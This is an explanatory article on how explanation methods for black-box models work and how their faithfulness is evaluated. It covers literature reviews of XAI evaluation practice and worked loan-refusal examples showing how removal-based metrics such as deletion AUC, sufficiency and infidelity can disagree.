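# Benchmarking explanation methods for black-box models

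## What explainers do and why their output is hard to check

An explanation method, or explainer, takes a machine-learning model, usually with one input, and returns an account of which inputs, rules or examples led to the model's output. Researchers build explainers because many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Benchmarking an explainer means scoring its explanations so that users can compare it with others. This is harder than scoring a model's predictions because a test set includes the correct predictions, while almost nobody has a list of correct explanations.

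### One refusal, several explanations

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asks to borrow 10,000. The model's output is "deny". The paper's explainer returns the rule that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are denied. It also returns two sets of changes that would have reversed the decision: being over 25 and asking for 5,000 or less, or working as a clerk and owning a car.

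Other explainers would give a different kind of explanation for the same refusal. Some return an attribution, a number for each input feature's contribution to the output. A feature is a column of the form here, but could be a pixel or word elsewhere. The missing job might get 0.45 and the size of the loan 0.25. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, prefer a plain statement to the applicant, such as "Your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got the loan."

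The lender's model is a black-box model, so people can observe its outputs but cannot directly see the reasons for them. The owner may keep the internals secret, or they may be open but unintelligible to people, as with most neural networks. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this refusal, while a global explanation describes the model's logic for every possible applicant. Model-agnostic explainers only need to send inputs to the model and collect its outputs, so they work on any model, while model-specific ones use the internals of a particular kind of model. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) also distinguish post-hoc methods, which explain an existing model, from models that are transparent by design. The methods below are all post-hoc and local.

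### How the common explainers work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) assumes that a simple model can approximate a complicated one near any single input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They record the model's output for each copy, then fit a linear model to those outputs. Each copy has the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and a cap on how many can be non-zero keeps it short. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the original model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The sampling and fitting also add uncertainty,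 which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Suppose the refusal score averages 0.2 over all applicants. It becomes 0.5 once we fix "no job", 0.3 if we fix only the loan amount, and 0.9 with both. Adding the job first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so the job gets the average, 0.45. The amount adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, which gives 0.25. Together they make 0.7, exactly the distance from 0.2 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For n features, the value of feature i is

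φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the expected output when we fix only the features in S.

The number of sets doubles with every feature, so Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets. It uses a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, but with weights that follow from the theory. Most models also cannot run with a column missing, so the missing values must be filled in. The usual shortcut draws them as if features were independent, which means the model may have to score impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

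Explainers for neural networks can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one feature changes. A gradient fails where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explainer gives x no credit, although x is the only thing that moved the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (a black image, for instance), travels in a straight line to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

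(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the example now gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in output. The attributions always sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

An explainer's output can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both set to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the features, but with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second. Both answers are valid because each accounts for the change in the model's output from the baseline used. The same issue arises whenever an explainer or a test replaces a feature with a baseline value, such as zero, an average or a blurred patch.

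*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a model-specific method for convolutional networks, which process images through layers of grids called feature maps. Each map registers some pattern at each position in the picture. The method takes the score for one class, such as "cat", and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of the maps in the last convolutional layer. The average gradient over a map's cells becomes that map's weight. The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only regions that count in favour of the class. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks, and software stretches it over the picture. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to a loan form, because the form has no grid of positions.

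*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) also explains individual outputs, using a rule, called an anchor, that nearly guarantees the output whatever the remaining features are. For a model trained on Lending Club loans, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, which led to "bad loan". An anchor's precision is the share of altered inputs meeting the rule that get the same output, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 0.95. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet the rule. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, each time keeping the candidate with the highest estimated precision, until sampling shows with high confidence that the rule meets the threshold. A reader can tell which other applicants an anchor covers, which a LIME explanation does not make clear.

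LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) produced the rule for the 22-year-old. It uses a genetic algorithm, rather than random changes to the input, to generate imaginary applicants similar to the real one, aiming for half with the same decision and half with the opposite one. The algorithm mutates and recombines candidates over several generations, keeping the fittest. LORE then fits a small decision tree to the resulting applicants. The real applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule, and the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes from this applicant become the counterfactual rules.

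Wachter and colleagues search for counterfactuals directly. They look for an altered input x′ that brings the output close to a target y′ while staying near the original x, by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raising λ until x′ comes close enough to the target. Here d is a distance, and much depends on it. On data about law students, they asked what would give one student an average predicted grade. The student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance the search returned an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Once they rescaled each feature by its spread, it returned 2.9 and 34.1, for the same student and the same model. Several counterfactuals can hold at once, and each one reveals only some of what a decision depends on. If a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, Wachter and colleagues warn, that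 is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Five qualities that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Some papers call it correctness or fidelity. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists several more names for it and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

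LIME and LORE both fit a simple model, called a surrogate. Surrogate fidelity, which is narrower than faithfulness, is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the black-box model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes it as accuracy with the black box's outputs treated as the correct answers. Explanations that cannot compute an output need a different measure, such as forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output after seeing explanations.

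Stability, also called robustness, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Bodria and colleagues give a metric for it, which is a formula that turns an explanation, and usually the model's responses, into a quality score. They compare the explanation eₓ for the applicant x with the explanations eₓ′ for similar applicants x′, and find the largest value of ‖eₓ − eₓ′‖ / ‖x − x′‖. A small value means the explainer is stable. Complexity is how many features an explanation uses, or how widely it spreads importance over them.

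An explanation can do well on four of these and fail on the fifth. Suppose the lender's model uses only one feature, whether the applicant owns a car, and refuses anyone who doesn't. Of 100 past applicants, 40 have no car, and 37 of those have no job either. Of the 60 car owners, 2 have no job. An explainer fits the surrogate "no job, refuse", which agrees with the model on 37 + 58 = 95 applicants, so its surrogate fidelity is high. A loan officer would find it reasonable. It uses one feature, so its complexity is very low, and small changes to the applicant's age or the loan amount do not change it. But it is unfaithful, because the model does not use employment. An applicant who finds work and applies again without a car will be refused again.

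Even the 95% agreement depends on which applicants we count. If we make up applicants whose job and car status vary independently, each with even odds, the agreement drops to 50%.

If a model treats people up to 25 differently from older people, its explanations for a 25-year-old and a 26-year-old should differ, so a perfect stability score would be a bad sign. A model that uses 200 columns may have no short, faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

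### When an explanation looks wrong

People often judge explanations by whether a few examples make sense. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) show why this goes wrong in *Unifying VXAI*. The model and the explainer can each be correct or flawed, but the viewer sees only the resulting explanation.

In the earlier example of job and car ownership, a sound model might depend on the job and a flawed model on car ownership. A correct explainer lists the feature the model depends on, while a flawed explainer lists the other, which is an easy mistake when the two features nearly always occur together.

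| Model | Explainer | Explanation on the screen | What the loan officer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (job) | Correct | "No job" | All is well, which is true |
| Flawed (car) | Flawed | "No job" | All is well, which is false twice over |
| Flawed (car) | Correct | "No car" | Something is wrong, but where? |
| Sound (job) | Flawed | "No car" | Something is wrong, but where? |

Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate these combinations with image heatmaps and count only the first as one where judging by eye leads to the right conclusion. In the second, the errors of a flawed model and a flawed explainer cancel and the result looks fine, though such a pairing can also produce nonsense. One could dispute the count, because an officer who always distrusts the model when an explanation looks odd will be right in the third case. But the same officer will reject a good model in the fourth, and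 cannot tell the two cases apart from what is on the screen.

In their work on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as the reasons, which have nothing to do with either subject. That list alone could just as well have come from a poor linear fit. The training data provided better evidence against the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Even this count shows only that the classifier could have exploited the word, not that it did.

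Jacovi and Goldberg think human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even if people work better with explanations, that does not show the explanations are faithful. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output.

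One way to check an explanation is to delete the features it ranks as important and see whether the output changes. But Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an image with pixels missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They found no empirical evaluation that could separate the effects of the model, the explainer and the test's own alterations. Instead, they wrote down axioms that any attribution method ought to satisfy and derived a method, Integrated Gradients, from them. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that it is the only method that fits, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Their own replacement proofs hold within a restricted class of methods. A method can also satisfy every axiom and still give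 different answers from different baselines, as the multiplication example showed.

Ideally, evaluators would score an explainer against ground truth, an independently known correct explanation. Researchers can get it by building a model or dataset so that they know the correct explanation in advance, but the lender has no such explanation for its own model.

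## What literature reviews say about how explainers are evaluated

Most developers of explainers have no correct explanations to score against. Several literature reviews have counted the evaluation methods researchers use instead. Many reviewers classify evaluations using the scheme in Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that researchers at the time mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

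### Three levels of evaluation

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the explainer's help. If an explainer is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers check whether doctors diagnose patients better with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should measure how much explanations written by people would help. Application-grounded evaluation gives strong evidence of usefulness, but experts' time is expensive.

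Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of experts and a simpler task instead of the real one. In forward simulation, volunteers use an explanation to predict whether the model will refuse a 22-year-old applicant. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, even if that decision is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, volunteers also see the decision and work out what would have to change to reverse it. In a simpler design, volunteers pick the better of two explanations, but this mostly measures plausibility, because they can choose without knowing anything about the model.

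Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula and no people. For example, a researcher might count the conditions in each explainer's rules and prefer the explainer with the shortest rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formulas are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that, say, shorter rules are easier to use. They also accept formulas when a method is immature or experiments would be unethical. They proposed a large table to find out which formulas can stand in for which tasks. It would have a row for each real task, a column for each method and the measured performance in each cell. They admitted that filling it would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

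The levels roughly rank the strength of evidence for an explanation's usefulness, with experts at the top, but they don't rank evidence for its faithfulness. Deleting a feature and recording the model's output involves no people, yet it examines the model directly. An unfaithful explanation can also lead users to better decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights.

### What 312 conference papers did

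In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted how often researchers use each kind of evidence. They searched the 2014–2020 proceedings of twelve large computer-science conferences for titles with words beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". This gave them 606 papers, or 494 after they dropped workshop papers, tutorials and other companion material. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. The figures on practice come from the 312 of those that introduced a new method.

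The selection is incomplete. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients at one of the twelve conferences, has none of the search words in its title. The reviewers also skipped appendices, so they would have missed any user study described only there.

Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58%, and 22% had a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so only about 16 papers had an evaluation at the application-grounded level. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Surprisingly, roughly half of the papers at the more application-oriented conferences had only anecdotal evidence, compared with 20–30% at the more theoretical ones.

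Nauta and colleagues cite two earlier reviews that found less evaluation. Adadi and Berrada (2018) found that only 5% of papers evaluated their method and quantified the result. Nunes and Jannach found evaluation beyond toy examples in 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the choice of conferences.

They also wanted to know which qualities researchers measure, and drew up twelve, the "Co-12" properties.

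| Group | Property | What it means for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | It is true to the model |
| | Completeness | It covers much of the model's behaviour |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| | Covariate complexity | Its features make sense to people and combine in simple ways |
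| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
| | Confidence | It includes how certain the output or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | It agrees with what people already know or believe |
| | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

Completeness has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's inner workings the explanation describes, and output-completeness is how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs.

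Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. For images, measuring coherence usually means comparing a heatmap with outlines or regions that people have marked. If a poor classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a heatmap that highlights the snow is correct but scores low on coherence, because the snow lies outside the dog's outline. So the 58% overstates how many papers tested faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring coherence and correctness separately and covering as many of the twelve properties as possible. They don't expect any explainer to do well on all of them, since a more complete explanation tends to be less compact.

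### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure than one in five in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI (XAI). In 253 of them, the title or abstract also contained a phrase suggesting that people took part, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these papers, discarded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the other 237. They did not count comparisons of explanations with human annotations. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the 18,254.

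Much of the gap comes from which papers the two teams counted. Nauta and colleagues read all 312 papers in their sample, which came from selective conferences and all introduced an explainer. Suh and colleagues used as their denominator every paper with the right keywords in its title or abstract, whether or not it introduced an explainer, and read only the 253.

The remaining 18,001 papers count as having no human study only because of their wording. To make the shortlist, a paper needed "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so an abstract that mentions a "user study", the usual name for such an experiment, is excluded unless it also contains a listed phrase. The 0.7% figure is therefore a lower bound, and the claim in the paper's title is stronger than the search can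 support. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%, but they report no check on a random sample of the unread papers, which would have shown how large the error is. If one in five of all 18,254 papers had a human study, the total would be about 4,000. The real number is probably well below that and well above 128.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. Many recruited college students even though the intended users were pilots or doctors. Many only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

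For more recent years, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covers 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. With a disagreement rate of 12%, a figure as low as 11% has weak support.

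The two reviews sampled different sets of papers, so comparing them does not show that user studies halved. Moshkovitz and colleagues covered only three of the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues used, and did not limit their review to papers that introduce an explainer. About a fifth of the papers they reviewed concern mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which often aims at scientific understanding rather than helping users.

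They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, asking each about a recent project. To evaluate their explanations, 44% had compared them with expert knowledge, 35% had used quantitative metrics and 12% had run a user study. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. One of the two most common complaints, made by 44%, was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, and people who found explainers useful may have been more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that evaluation is no stricter outside published papers.

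### Forty-one groups of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics for evaluating explainers, leaving out evaluation with people. Keyword searches find few metrics, because new ones usually appear in papers about new explainers and their names aren't standardized. The team therefore started from existing reviews. Database queries, last run in January 2025, returned 673 papers, but only 6 proposed a metric that met the criteria. A manual search added 39. The team then followed references to the original proposals, and the references in those, until they found almost nothing new, which added another 317. Altogether they considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362.

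Those 362 papers contain more than 400 metrics, many of which differ only in settings or small details. Dembinsky and colleagues merged them into 41 groups. One group covers the size of an explanation, whether a researcher counts the rules in a list, the levels of a decision tree or the features above some threshold.

They then matched the groups to seven desiderata, or desirable qualities. Two concern the human reader: parsimony (the explanation is short) and plausibility (it agrees with human expectations). The other five are technical:

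- coverage: every input gets an explanation
- fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning
- continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations
- consistency: repeated runs give the same explanation
- efficiency: the explainer is fast and works on many kinds of model

Fidelity has by far the most metrics, with 18 groups and another 3 that partly address it. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have 2 each, and efficiency has 1. Efficiency has so few because one metric, running time, covers most of it, not because researchers have neglected it. People keep inventing new fidelity metrics because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it.

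Dembinsky and colleagues also excluded papers that only reused an existing metric, so a metric that one team proposed and hundreds of others adopted would count once. Eight of the 41 groups are based on a single paper.

The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer. Some of these papers use artificial data with a planted answer. Others use real data in which people have marked what they consider relevant, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this tends to measure plausibility. If a model relies on the background of a picture, as the husky classifier does, a faithful explanation will get a low score against these marks, so not all 119 papers test faithfulness.

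They also warn that evaluation can be circular, because some explainers, especially those that generate counterfactuals, optimise the same quantity that researchers later use to evaluate them. For example, Wachter and colleagues' search minimises the distance between the original input and the altered one, so a small distance is not independent evidence of quality. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing an explainer with random explanations and using several metrics, prioritising fidelity when in doubt.

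Reviews of this kind show what researchers publish as evidence and where there are gaps. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues found only 2 of the 41 groups of metrics used on explanations in natural language. They did not run the metrics themselves, whereas Bodria and colleagues included a numerical benchmark in their survey. Counting papers cannot show that a popular metric measures what its inventors intended, and an explainer that nobody has tested on people may still be useful.

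### One word, several meanings

The reviews are harder to compare because they use different names for the same qualities. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) identifies the lack of standard definitions of soundness, completeness, faithfulness and stability as an obstacle to benchmarking. The table compares the terms in two of the reviews above with those in Stefanowski's *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

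| Quality | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Stefanowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation reflects what the model does (faithfulness) | Correctness | Fidelity | No separate term |
| A simple model gives the same outputs as the black box (surrogate fidelity) | Fidelity, a test of output-completeness | Output faithfulness, a metric group under fidelity | Fidelity |
| Same input, same explanation | Consistency | Consistency | Identity |
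| Similar inputs, similar explanations (stability) | Continuity | Continuity | Stability |
| The explanation is short (low complexity) | Compactness | Parsimony | Compactness and simplicity |
| The explanation fits human expectations (plausibility) | Coherence | Plausibility | No separate term |

"Fidelity" is the most confusing term. The lender's surrogate "no job, refuse" has a fidelity of 95% by Stefanowski's definition but poor fidelity by Dembinsky and colleagues' definition, because it is based on the wrong feature. Yet Dembinsky and colleagues also list agreement between outputs as one way to measure fidelity. Readers therefore have to check which formula a paper uses when it reports "high fidelity".

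Reviews disagree about what "consistency" should require. Nauta and colleagues include the requirement that two models with the same outputs for every input get the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can behave identically and still work differently inside. The dispute matters mainly for explainers that use a model's internals, because an explainer that only observes outputs could not distinguish the two models.

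"Plausibility" has a different meaning when the explanation is a counterfactual. Stefanowski uses it to mean that the altered input looks like real data. The law student's grade-point average of 8.4 is implausible in this sense because it is impossible, whatever a reader thinks of the explanation.

### A reporting card, tried on one metric

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found five recurring problems. Researchers introduce metrics without naming the property they target, and report results without the context in which they hold. They seldom analyse how sensitive a new metric is to its settings, or discuss cases where metrics disagree. Many also provide no code. As a modest remedy, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed an evaluation card, a form with twelve fields in four parts that researchers would attach to any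 paper introducing a metric. They filled one in for a common metric, deletion AUC (area under the curve).

| Part of the card | What authors fill in | Entry for deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, target properties, level of evaluation | "Faithfulness / Fidelity"; functionally grounded |
| Scope and context | Model, type of data, local or global explanations; assumptions | Local attributions for images and text; assumes a meaningful baseline value |
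| Implementation and validation | Code, validation evidence, ways to game the metric, known failures | Public code; very sensitive to the baseline value; an explainer can gain by picking features whose removal makes the input look unnatural; misleading when features are highly correlated |
| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, what to do when they disagree, when not to use the metric | Often paired with insertion AUC, which adds features instead; unsuitable as the only test |

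To compute deletion AUC, a researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and plots the model's confidence after each removal. The score is the area under the plot, and a smaller area is better. Suppose a loan application has four features and the model is 0.9 confident in refusing it. With explainer A's ranking, confidence falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With explainer B's, it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas are about 0.28 for A and 0.58 for B. A does better because removing its top feature had a large effect.

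Nobody could learn this from the card. The template has no field for stating whether a high or low score is better, and the example describes a rapid fall in confidence as a "high" score, although a rapid fall makes the area small, so someone with the card and the two numbers would choose B.

The card also has no separate field for the baseline value a study used. It includes a warning that results depend heavily on the baseline, but two teams using different baselines could still attach identical cards to scores that aren't comparable. The entry "Faithfulness / Fidelity" doesn't specify which meaning of fidelity applies, and Gipiškis and Kurasova concede that the template does not settle whether the two words mean the same thing.

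The warnings about gaming and correlated features are more useful, because papers seldom include them. But many later papers reuse a metric with other settings, and a card published only with the paper that introduced the metric will not help much with those. They would need their own shorter card giving the baseline value, the order of removal and the direction of the scale.

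## Tests that remove features and watch the model's output

Removal tests delete or replace features and record how the model's output changes. Deletion AUC, the metric on the sample evaluation card, is one of many such tests. They need no ground truth, only a model that can score the altered inputs. But different formulas can rank two explanations in opposite orders. The altered inputs can also be unlike the training data, and researchers are still looking for a good remedy for this.

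### The formulas, applied to one refusal

Suppose the lender's refusal score depends on four warning signs, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. A is a missed rent payment, B a missed card payment, C a short credit history and D a large loan. The score is

s = 0.1 + 0.4·max(A, B) + 0.3·C·D.

An applicant with none of the four signs scores 0.1. One missed payment adds 0.4, and a second adds nothing more. A short history and a large loan together add 0.3, but neither adds anything alone. An applicant with all four signs therefore scores 0.8. We remove a sign by setting it to its baseline value of 0. Because we know everything about this model, hidden facts about it cannot explain a conflict between two metrics.

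Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to explanations that name a set of features, R. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both in 2020 for text, where the features are words:

comprehensiveness = s(all features) − s(all features except R)

sufficiency = s(all features) − s(only R).

High comprehensiveness is good because removing R should lower the score. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because R alone should keep the score high. If the explanation names only A, removing A leaves the score at 0.8 because B still triggers the penalty, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only A gives 0.5, so sufficiency is 0.3. If the explanation names only C, removing C lowers the score to 0.5 and keeping only C gives 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.7. {C} is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and {A} is better by sufficiency.

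Naming a set requires someone to decide how large it should be. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this by using the whole ranking. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes both as paths between the original input and a baseline input. With d features and s_k for the score after k removals, the deletion area is

area = (1/d) × Σ (s_{k−1} + s_k)/2, for k from 1 to d,

and a small area is good. Insertion starts from the baseline input and puts features back, most important first, so a large area is good. For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, who proposed the pair in 2018, put pixels back onto a blurred copy of the picture.

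The Shapley values of the four signs A, B, C and D are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Deleting the signs in that order gives scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, an area of 0.4375. Deleting them in the order C, A, B, D gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, an area of 0.3875, which is better because lower is better for deletion. Insertion, where higher is better, favours the Shapley order, with 0.4875 against 0.3875. A similar metric to deletion, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the falls s₀ − s_k over all steps, including the zero at the start. Higher is better for AOPC, so it agrees with deletion, giving 0.36 for the Shapley order and 0.40 for C, A, B, D.

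The area also depends on where the curve starts. If an input's score starts at 0.4 and removals never raise it, its deletion area cannot exceed 0.4, so even a bad explanation would beat the Shapley order above. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) deals with this by grouping detections with similar starting scores and comparing two sets of images only within each group. Dividing each curve by its starting score instead gives unstable results when the model barely detects the pedestrian.

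Two other metrics treat the attributions as predictions. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity (2019) adds up the attributions of whatever the test removes, compares the sum with the actual fall in the score, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²],

where φ is the list of attributions, I is the amount taken away from each feature and E is the average over many choices of I. Low is good. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), removes random sets S of a fixed size and calculates the correlation between the two quantities:

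faithfulness correlation = Corr(s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φⱼ for j in S).

An obvious alternative to the Shapley values is to score each sign by how much the model's output falls when only that sign is removed, which gives (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3). If we remove one sign at a time, this alternative has an infidelity of exactly 0, while the Shapley values have 0.031. The table compares the two explanations on all the metrics, with ties in a ranking broken alphabetically.

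| Metric | Good score | Shapley values (0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15) | Single falls (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Low | **0.4375** | 0.4875 |
| Insertion area | High | **0.4875** | 0.4375 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two features | High | **0.4** | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency, top two features | Low | **0.3** | 0.4 |
| Infidelity, removing one at a time | Low | 0.031 | **0** |
| Infidelity, removing pairs | Low | **0.002** | 0.042 |
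| Faithfulness correlation, one at a time | High | −1 | **1** |
| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | High | **0.77** | −0.77 |

Removing two features at a time instead of one reverses which explanation scores better on both infidelity and faithfulness correlation. When the test removes only one of the missed payments, A or B, the score doesn't change because the other is still present, so both look useless. When it removes pairs, it sometimes removes both missed payments, and the score falls by 0.4, whereas the rival explanation predicted no fall. A paper that reports a faithfulness correlation without the size of the removed sets therefore omits a detail that can decide the result.

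### Where the conflicts come from

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega trace such reversals to three choices in every metric: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They express eight metrics in terms of these choices.

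Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the features selected by the explanation are removed, and a larger fall is better. AOPC averages the fall over many removals, and again a larger fall is better. Sufficiency compares the score on the original input with the score on the selected features alone, and a smaller fall is better. Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top features instead of deleting them. It counts changes in either direction, so an explanation gets credit for identifying a feature that was lowering the score. Infidelity measures whether the fall matches the amount predicted by the attributions. Faithfulness correlation only measures whether larger falls go with larger attributions, so doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged but make infidelity much worse.

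Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the rankings given by the other two. Their model has four on-off features and a full score of 20. Switching a feature on never lowers the score, so the proof does not rely on odd model behaviour. Of three attributions, (12, 3, 2, 1) has a perfect infidelity of 0 but the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness, while (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best sufficiency and (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness.

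Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers all require an explanation to be accurate about the model, but that this requirement is incomplete. On their account, researchers do not hold rival ideas of faithfulness, and the metrics are not noisy measurements of the same thing. An explanation such as "missed rent payment" could mean that the refusal score depends on the missed rent, which is false here because the card payment would have had the same effect. It could also mean that missed rent is enough to raise the score substantially, which is true. Nobody can check the explanation's accuracy before deciding which meaning is intended, and Shanklin and colleagues think that decision should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

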